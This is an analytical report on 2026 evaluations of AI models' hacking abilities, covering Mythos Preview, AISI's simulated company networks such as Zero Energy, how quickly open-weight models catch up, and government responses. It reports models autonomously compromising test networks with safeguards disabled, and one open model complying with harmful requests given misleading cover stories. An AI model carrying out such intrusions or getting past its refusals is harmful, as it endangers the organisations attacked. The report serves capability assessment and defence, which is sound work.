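The Aurora and H5N1 records contain far more evidence about defenders than about attackers. To show that an announcement helped attackers, someone would have to work out what the attackers would have done without it.

The best evidence would be a budget request, recruitment notice or seized chat log in which a group gives the announcement as its reason for starting. Intelligence agencies may have such material, but they seldom publish it quickly. Dates can help too. If a group had hired its team and bought its computers before April, Anthropic's announcement was not its reason for starting, though the group might have worked faster afterwards. If several groups that had shown no earlier interest began within weeks of the announcement, that would be fairly strong evidence of harm.

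Investigators could also compare techniques. If attackers adopted announced techniques much sooner than equally useful ones that nobody had publicised, the publicity was probably the reason. Investigators would need to choose the comparison techniques carefully, because companies tend to publicise their most impressive results, which attackers would want to copy anyway.

There is little evidence so far on whether announcing a capability helps attackers. Researchers have used cheap open-weight models to find a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, but they knew beforehand that there was something to find. This suggests that published details make imitation easier. However, the researchers were not attackers, and the flaw already had a patch.

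The AI-assisted attacks that the UK NCSC reported from September relied on weak or leaked credentials and other easy ways in, not on the zero-days that Anthropic had demonstrated, so they don't show that the April announcement helped attackers. Free tools may have helped these attackers more than the announcement did. If the announcement led a state agency to begin its own search for zero-days in April, that search would be much harder to spot and might not appear in any public report for years.

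## How far test results carry over to real networks

During 2026, these tests became a better guide to whether the same thing could happen on a company's own network. Anthropic's April figures concern single programs, AISI's spring tests used an imitation company with weak defences, and its December test used one with strong defences. But even the December test had no security staff on duty to notice the intruder and cut it off.

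### Anthropic's own figures

In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, compared with 2 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A model can write many exploits for the same flaw, so Firefox did not necessarily have 181 flaws. In the exploit-building test that Ottenheimer examined, Mythos Preview rarely succeeded without the two most productive bugs.

A ninety-fold increase in exploits also doesn't require a ninety-fold increase in skill. Building an exploit takes several steps, and a failure at any of them spoils the attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes about 0.6% of its attempts (0.6¹⁰). If it improves to 95% per step, it completes about 60%, roughly a hundred times as many. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in finished exploits,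 which partly reconciles Anthropic's figures with Marcus's view that the model was close to the trend.

Outsiders checked similar claims. Mozilla's fixes show that the flaws the model found in Firefox were real, though a fix doesn't prove that anyone could have exploited the flaw. In CAISI's exploit-building test, Mythos Preview did much better than Anthropic's best public model. This supports the claim of a large advantage, but CAISI used its own scale and did not recount the 181.

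Anthropic's published costs for its searches are also easy to misread. If, hypothetically, a run costs $50 and one run in a hundred finds a serious flaw, each serious flaw costs $5,000 to find on average. A reader who sees only the cost of the successful run will underestimate the cost of the search by a factor of 100.

### AISI's spring tests

AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023, at first by asking them questions in a chat. It later moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

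When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, it published a slightly lower figure for Mythos Preview than before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. AISI may have changed the tasks or run them again. Its two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the two models were about equally good at these tasks.

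An attack on a company combines many skills that the challenges test separately. AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", covers an attack from first exploring a company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

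A model that stops at step 22 has failed the test, but a criminal watching it could continue the attack from there. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. The model kept doing better with larger budgets up to that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might have got better results.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

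In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its training. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's success rate. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

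The result on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, is more informative. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, and AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was therefore a poor guide to what the same family of models could do the next month.

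| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first; 3 of 10 in the May report |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
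| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network of a fictional company, Zero Energy. The network has separate sections for corporate work, network management and research. According to Help Net Security, its protections include single sign-on (one login for many services), a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity. AISI told the models, without giving any hints, to recover the scrambled administrator password for the research section, which would give them control of that section's Windows systems.

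AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the test had no planted route to the goal. This made it much harder. When a range has a planted route, a solution is known to exist, and a persistent solver will eventually find its parts. Zero Energy might have had no solution. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, second-hand, that the UK NCSC had reviewed the design without finding a complete route.

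GPT-6.2 Astra found one in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra found one in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models approached the task somewhat like a research project, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour, $50 run was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, so the median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect to pay. These prices cover only tokens, not the attacker's time or the cost of getting into a network in the first place. No runs failed, so failures added nothing to the cost. With a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, an attacker would pay for more than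 three attempts, on average, for each success.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row could still involve some luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so Astra's rate on this range is probably higher. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so they measure how reliably the model beats that network. They are a sample of only one for estimating how many other networks it could beat.

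AISI's published comparison on Zero Energy covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models later. The test therefore can't establish Infosecurity Magazine's conclusion that the Astra models were "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, although that may be true. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is much more direct because that model attempted the same range.

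Zero Energy comes fairly close to testing one of the two conditions in OpenAI's definition of Critical, whether a model can attack a hardened target from start to finish. But no single simulated network can show that a model meets the other condition, which concerns zero-days in many hardened real-world systems.

### Which way each limit pushes the result

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test overstates what a customer could do with the commercial versions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who keeps trying may still get past these refusals. But a 15-hour attack requires the model to keep complying throughout while OpenAI monitors its use, and OpenAI could end the attack by closing the account.

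This limit matters much less to an organisation planning for 2027, when attackers may have an open-weight model with the same skill and no working safeguards. Switching the safeguards off, as AISI did, is the right way to test what attackers could do with such a model.

The lack of human defenders probably helped the models more than anything else. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security operations centre (a team that watches for alerts and responds to them) and no AI doing that job. At the median pace, an attack that began at 6 pm on a Friday would finish at about 9:30 am on Saturday. A company with a night shift would have many chances to stop it, but one whose IT staff go home for the weekend might have none.

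An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline "can still take an hour". The article warns that people cannot respond in time to an intrusion that goes from first foothold to stolen data in minutes. Zero Energy was much slower, so an hour's delay would still have left most defenders time to act if they recognised the attack early.

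Nobody knows how well the Astra models would have hidden from such a team, but Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra give some indication. On challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, the model's average success was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Astra had improved at the skills that help on the Zero Energy range, but hardly at all at evasion, which the range does not require. Claims that the range results would carry over to real, well-staffed companies therefore look doubtful.

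AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections because they didn't work well on a simulated computer running inside another simulated computer. The set includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the machine. Since the models' goal was to recover a login secret, this may have made their job easier. How much easier depends on the routes they took, since a route that never touched those protected secrets would have worked anyway. The test is also a less biased guide to companies that have never turned Credential Guard on.

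The last main limit is that an error in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal services directly. AISI had intended them to take over the outward-facing machines first. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". Professional testers often choose to start there because they assume that someone in a large company will eventually let an attacker in. The result is therefore decent evidence about what happens after a break-in, but it can't show whether the models could have broken in from outside.

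AISI's reviewers had missed the router error, according to Diario TI. This makes the test less clean but in one way more realistic, because experienced people make such mistakes on live networks too. For under £150 in tokens, a model found another mistake on one of AISI's own platforms, where an ordinary user could have reached other users' work and data by chaining five separate steps. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. One platform is only an anecdote, but this was a real configuration, not one built as a test.

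The other differences between Zero Energy and a real attack push in both directions:

| Condition in the test | Effect on the models' task |
|---|---|
| Security patches dated from before September 2026 | Easier than on a promptly patched network; realistic for a company that patches quarterly |
| The run ended once the model had the administrator's scrambled password | Easier; a real attacker must still steal data or do damage |
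| Small network | Less to search, but fewer forgotten weak spots |
| No cloud services, which most organisations use | Unclear, because attacking them takes different skills |
| No real users and no accumulation of old systems | Probably harder, with nobody to trick and less neglected equipment |
| No internet connection | Harder; the models could not look anything up or download tools |
| No person steering, and a limited budget | Harder |

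AISI thinks the models' real capabilities probably exceed what it measured, and Engadget describes the results as a minimum. That is reasonable for the models' skill, since better supporting software, more money or human help could all improve it. But real attacks could succeed less often than the attacks in the tests, because a defender can stop even a skilled attacker by unplugging the right machine.

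### The UK NCSC's inference about British networks

In the UK NCSC's post, Haigh suggested that the newest models could perhaps compromise some share of British company networks. Part of his reasoning was that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. A model that can compromise Zero Energy should also be able to compromise less secure networks.

Real networks can't always be ranked as more or less secure than Zero Energy, because a company can be worse in one respect and better in another. A regional hospital might have old servers and shared passwords, but also a contractor who monitors its network day and night. Zero Energy has excellent passwords but nobody monitoring its network. The hospital would be easier to break into and perhaps harder to stay in, so the test result doesn't show which of the two is safer.

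For an attack to succeed, the attacker has to get into the network, take control of it from the inside, and do both before anyone stops them. The share of attacked companies that fall is

share = P(gets in) × P(takes control, once in) × P(nobody stops it in time, given the first two).

As an invented example, suppose attackers use such a model against 1,000 companies and get into 10% of them. They could take control of 80% of those, but defenders stop half of these takeovers, so attackers end up controlling 40 companies. If the model became perfect at taking control, the number would rise only to 50. If attackers got into 30% of companies instead of 10%, it would rise to 120. Zero Energy provides evidence only about how often a model could take control once inside, and the other two rates can easily make more difference to the total.

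The attacker also needs a capable model that will carry out hacking requests. In December 2026 that meant bypassing OpenAI's safeguards or finding another way to use a comparable model. Haigh's statement about what models *could* do is therefore not a forecast of how many companies attackers would hit that winter.

The autumn's real attacks, in which cheaper models got into networks through weak passwords and leaked keys, provide some evidence on the other two terms. CISA, the American cyber agency, says it responded to "numerous incidents" involving these attack frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. In the UK, more organisations reported AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. So attackers using AI do get in,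 and defenders don't always stop them. But people chose at least some of these targets and could take over from the software at any point, whereas Haigh was writing about models acting alone.

Cheap agents would also mean more attempts to hack ordinary companies. Roth expects them to look closely at in-house applications, forgotten web addresses and old code, so more companies could be breached even if each attempt's chance of success stayed the same.

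Haigh's inference is believable largely because it is so modest. "Some share" could mean one network in a thousand, and a model could probably take over at least that many in a country with many poorly maintained networks. He also drew on what his agency commonly sees in British companies, evidence that outsiders can't inspect. But the test can't be used to calculate a percentage, and a result of "12 out of 12" doesn't mean that any particular company's network would certainly fall.

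### An experiment that could settle it

AISI could find out how much each known flaw in the test mattered by correcting them one at a time. It could fix the router, install current patches and restore the missing Windows protections, perhaps by using physical machines, and compare each version with the original. Twelve runs on each of the four versions would cost about $8,000 in tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, and the engineers' time would cost far more.

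Adding human defenders to the test is harder. They would have to work normal shifts without knowing when an attack was coming, because people who expect an intruder notice things they would otherwise miss. Twelve runs at the median pace would take about 185 staffed hours. The test would also need a different measure of success, such as whether the model stole a chosen file before the team shut it out. Having a skilled human attack the same team would show whether the model was an unusual threat or the team was weak.

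AISI plans to address part of this. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. In April, AISI had said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and would track how AI-assisted penetration tests performed on real systems.

Even a perfect version of Zero Energy would be one network, designed by experts. To estimate what share of British companies a model could take over, researchers would need to test it on a sample of them. They could choose firms at random within each size and industry, ask permission, and copy each firm's configuration into an isolated range so the model couldn't break anything customers rely on. If the model took over 12 of 60 such networks, the best estimate would be 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 32%. If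 it took over none, the true share would probably be below 5%. Either result would be much more useful to an insurer or a minister than another 12 runs on the same range.

A sample of this kind would probably make the estimate too low, because companies that agree to let a government institute copy their network are likely to be better run than those that refuse. A copy would also leave out much of what employees do, such as reusing a password or approving a login request they didn't make.

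Penetration tests on live systems would capture more of that. Many companies already pay for them, and Switzerland's cyber agency recommends them regularly as a defence against the new attack frameworks. Testers could let a model try first, under supervision, and then have their own people try, so that the two could be compared on the same company's systems. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), about the British government's trials of frontier models in its cyber defence, acknowledges that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real ones.

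## How soon others can match a withheld model

A capability that one developer withholds can still spread in four ways. A rival lab can build a model that matches it, the same developer can sell a successor, an open-weight model can catch up, or someone can steal the model. In 2026, rival and successor models came first, within weeks, but their developers sold them with safeguards and could close an abusive customer's account. Open-weight models offer neither protection, so the time they take to catch up is the best guide to how long defenders have. Most estimates of that time are four to seven months.

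### Rival labs

By 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. AISI found the two models about equally good at expert hacking tasks, and GPT-5.5 soon finished AISI's Last Ones range. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one reverse-engineering task (working out how a program works without its source code) that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

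OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in three weeks, so the short gap shows how close the two companies already were. It is weak evidence of how long a lab starting from scratch would need to copy a rival.

GPT-5.5 was also weaker at building exploits, doing roughly three quarters as well as Mythos Preview on two tests. CAISI used the first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Mosk also cites a larger academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, on which Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

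Mythos Preview's lead didn't last long either. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol by early August, and *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reports scores for Sol and its successor that are well above Mythos Preview's.

| Model | Date (2026) | Access | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | Chosen organisations | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Public, with safeguards | 40.7 |
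| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Public, with safeguards | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Open-weight | 21.4 or 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Open-weight | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On sale by 7 August | Public, with safeguards | 78.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Public, with safeguards | 100 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has two published scores, presumably because the testers ran it differently. Gaps of a few points in this table therefore mean little.

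### Anthropic's own successor

On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards. In May it had said that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model, so it evidently changed its assessment within weeks. The export-control order, which covered Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, interrupted access later in June. The US government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", as Riegler and colleagues recount.

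Anthropic had promised to keep Mythos Preview off the market, but not other models with the same level of skill. Attackers gain from Fable 5 only if they can get round its safeguards, but they have many more chances to try than they did when about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview.

A successor can also make the capability cheaper. OpenAI started selling GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost about 40% as much as the older model's.

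### Open-weight models

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a given open model and counting the months between their releases. It published its first such analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

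The range applies to the best open model at the time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model even when it was new. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer test networks than tasks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

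Other estimates are similar:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | General ability, using outside data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, a research organisation | General ability | 4 months |
| Andrew Strait of AISI, in June | Open models and leading frontier systems | 5–7 months |
| AISI, in July | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4–7 months |
| NIST, on GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
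| UK NCSC, in December | Cyber, citing AISI | 4–6 months |
| Experts cited by Techzine | Any developer matching Mythos Preview | 6–18 months |

Strait's estimate comes from *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). NIST is the US standards institute that houses CAISI. The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the seven draw on AISI's cyber work and CAISI tests models jointly with AISI.

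A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in skill. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model 4 months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and a model 7 months behind about 36% as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the February trend, and AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

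The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, exactly 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. In April, Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 22 on average.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in Anthropic's tests it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. On this measure, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the withheld Mythos Preview in four to five months, close to the bottom of AISI's range.

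By then, the leading developers had stronger models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, the best result it had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

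Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Tenzai's staff and software presumably contributed much to the win, but a criminal group could also hire skilled people and download the same models.

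For an attacker, the lag may be shorter than these figures. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the testers of Kimi K3 had switched off the safeguards of the closed models they compared it with. The comparison therefore measured skill, but criminals have to use the versions on sale, which have their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 is already more useful to some attackers than GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable but will refuse to write them an exploit. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and in Anthropic's tests it complied with harmful requests 64% of the time when they came with a misleading cover story.

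Open models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at one of its ranges at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, although the extra attempts won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Why equal scores can hide different abilities

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Its milestones start with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and end with hijacking the target by running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% but didn't reach the final milestone on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20.

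Suppose, to simplify, that there are five milestones worth equal points. One model completes two milestones on all 41 flaws and scores 40%. Another completes all five on 16 flaws and none on the other 25, and scores 39%. The scores are nearly the same, but the first model can't take over anything, while the second has 16 working attacks. The number of completed exploits is therefore a better measure of danger than the average score. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview is more worrying than the ExploitBench scores because it counted exploits that worked.

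A model can also do well on a hacking test by remembering code. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Realtid reports that recalled code played a part in about 80% of its successes. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed. It can't do that with a company's private software or with a flaw that has been in the original for 20 years. GLM-5.3 might have found some of the planted flaws without the recalled code, so the share of successes that depended on memory may be lower than 80%.

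ExploitBench may have a similar problem. The flaws it tests are public and date from after 2023, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on descriptions of them. That would make those models appear to be catching up faster than they are.

### AISLE and the flaws that small models found

The security company AISLE claimed that small, cheap models could find the same flaws that Anthropic had showcased with Mythos Preview. But AISLE gave its models the relevant code, which Mythos Preview had to find first, so the result doesn't show that they could have matched Mythos Preview on the whole task. If they could have, the lag for finding flaws was zero and Anthropic withheld very little.

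An invented example shows the difference between recognising a flaw in a preselected function and finding it in a whole program. A program has 20,000 functions (small blocks of code), one of which contains a serious flaw. A cheap model recognises the flaw 90% of the time but raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. If a researcher shows it only the faulty function, it looks excellent. If it has to search the whole program, it will probably flag the real flaw, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. At an hour per alarm, one person would need about six months to check them. A test that uses only faulty code can't reveal the false alarms, because a model that answered "vulnerable" every time would get full marks.

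Some flaws also involve several parts of a program that look harmless on their own. Choosing the right extract for a model to examine may then take most of the effort. The very small model that Riegler and colleagues tested depended almost entirely on this kind of help for its success.

AISLE's result still has some value for flaws where a computer can check the alarms. Mosk explains that memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of a stored list, make a program crash or set off an automatic checker, so a model can test its own guesses at almost no cost. A cheap model with a high false-alarm rate could be quite useful for finding these flaws. It would be much less useful for finding a missing permission check, which no automatic test can confirm because the program runs normally without the check.

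The best evidence that open models can search a whole program comes from AgentFlow, a system described by Riegler and colleagues that automatically improves the harness around a model. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser. The vendor confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that let a web page's code escape the sandbox, the barrier between that code and the rest of the computer.

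The search took 192 specialised chips and seven days, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* puts the price of an exploit for an unknown browser flaw at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. Finding a flaw is only part of building an exploit, but a well-funded criminal group could afford the search. So AISLE was probably right that attackers could still search for flaws while Mythos Preview was withheld. Its test can't show that cheap models search as well as Mythos Preview, and the ExploitBench results suggest they were much worse at turning a flaw into an attack.

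### Stealing or copying the model

Theft could eliminate the lag at any time, which makes the lag hard to forecast. In the best-known precedent, Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly online. Glasswing members can use Mythos Preview but don't receive its weights, so a careless member can't leak the model in the same way. The reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview shows that outsiders can get a login, but that is far easier than copying the weights from Anthropic's computers. A thief would also need expensive hardware to run the model, which states could afford but most small criminal groups could not.

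A rival can copy some of a strong model's skill without stealing anything, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called *distillation*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense because the public versions of American models tend to refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples. If so, restricting Mythos Preview also slowed imitators by keeping its exploits out of their training data.

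### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had tried withholding a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing text, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August.

On 22 August 2019, 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the version OpenAI was withholding. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the withheld version on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

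The GPT-2 story is more useful as a measure of how quickly others can match a withheld model than as the false alarm people often call it. Two people with a small budget matched the model in about six months. OpenAI had published GPT-2's design and described its training data, which gave them an advantage that Anthropic's rivals lack. However, today's imitators are large companies, and some can train their models on the answers of models already on sale.

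The delay was also less useful in 2019, because nobody can make a society resistant to fake news in six months. A software maker can fix a particular flaw in that time, but only if it looks for it. RUSI cites RAND research that found exploits for secret flaws stayed useful for 6.9 years on average, so very few of the flaws that Mythos Preview could find in April would have disappeared by August without a deliberate search.

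### When an open model might match Astra

The UK NCSC's lag of 4 to 6 months would end between early January and early March 2027 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release. But Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh as forecasting only that comparable open models would "likely become available" during 2027. That allows for the first one arriving in December, nearly 16 months after Astra.

The difference could determine whether defenders finish their repairs in time. A company that started 12 months of repairs on 1 December 2026 would be done before an open model released at the end of 2027, but would be exposed for most of that year if the model arrived by early March.

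There are good reasons to think the window from January to March is too early. Open models were further behind on AISI's long simulated attacks than on short tasks, and Astra's most impressive result was on a long simulated attack. Seven months from the release would be early April. If the model to match is GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale on 17 November, the 4 to 6 months end between mid-March and mid-May. The lag also describes the pace of ordinary progress, whereas Astra may have been another jump.

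However, AISI's lag of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview. Counted from the model's announcement, that period ran from 7 August to 7 November 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out in August with almost the same rate of working exploits. One success on one developer's test is limited evidence for a forecasting method, but it's the closest available check on AISI's lag. The first half of 2027 therefore seems the most sensible period to plan for, with some chance that the open model comes earlier.

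### Tests that would settle the dispute

AISI could run each leading open-weight model on Zero Energy as soon as it comes out. For a fair comparison, it should use the original network, including the router error that helped the Astra models, and the same spending limits. If an open model reliably succeeds by early March 2027, the lag of 4 to 6 months will have held even for a long, hard task. If none has succeeded by the end of the year, Haigh's forecast was probably too pessimistic. A single batch of failures would be weaker evidence, since a model that succeeds in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 7% chance of failing 12 in a row.

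Settling AISLE's claim requires a search without hints. Anthropic has published hashes of flaws it had found by 7 April but not yet described, and these flaws would make good tests. Once the maintainers have fixed a flaw and Anthropic has released its write-up, researchers can give an open model the whole of the old version of the program and see whether it finds the flaw. They should also run the model on the repaired version, because if it reports the same flaw there, its first report was only a lucky guess.

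The researchers would have to use a model released before the write-up, so that its training data can't include the answer. This is easy with open-weight models because a downloaded copy doesn't change. In 2028, researchers could test a copy of GLM-5.3 from August 2026 and still learn what an attacker could have found with it in August 2026. They should give every model the same harness and budget, and publish the number of false alarms and the cost of the failed searches. They would also need to include flaws that people or other tools discovered, because a test made up entirely of flaws Mythos Preview found would favour that model.

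## How governments responded to the demonstrations

Governments began to act within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, long before anyone knew when others would match the model. They met banks, wrote to companies, shortened patching deadlines and asked for access to the new models. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using two of them.

A government can try to change any of the quantities in the earlier timing example: when a company starts repairs, how long they take, and how long attackers wait for the capability. If a company would otherwise finish late, starting repairs a month sooner helps as much as shortening them by a month or delaying attackers by a month.

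Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so the best dividing line between government responses before and after release is 9 June, when Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5. However, GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April.

| Date (2026) | Measure | Before or after a general release | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Bank of Canada meets the financial sector | Before | When banks start repairs |
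| 15 April | UK ministers write to business leaders | Before | When companies start repairs |
| 25 May | UK and Australia agree to share findings | Before | When governments learn of a new capability |
| June | Canada seeks access through its Cyber Centre | Mythos Preview still withheld | How fast Canada finds its own flaws |
| 10 June | CISA sets a three-day deadline | One day after Fable 5's release | How long repairs take |
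| 12 June | US suspends foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Three days after Fable 5's release | How long attackers wait |
| 30 November | UK prime minister announces cyber reviews and a G20 plan | After both Astra models went on sale | How long repairs take and, later, what developers must do |

### Warnings to banks and businesses

The Bank of Canada met with the country's financial sector three days after Anthropic's announcement. In the United States, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met with bank chiefs. According to The Record, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that the cyber risks could be systemic, meaning they could threaten the whole financial system. Banks rely on each other for payments and often buy software from the same suppliers, so a single flaw could stop several of them at once.

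JPMorganChase, one of the American banks, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and could use Mythos Preview on its own software, while most other banks had only the warning to act on.

The British letter of 15 April went to businesses of all kinds. It cited AISI's test of Mythos Preview, so it relied less on Anthropic's claims than most warnings that month did. Technology secretary Kendall and security minister Jarvis told companies that regulators would issue advice. They also recommended Early Warning, a free UK NCSC service that alerts organisations to possible attacks on them and is useful whatever model the attackers have.

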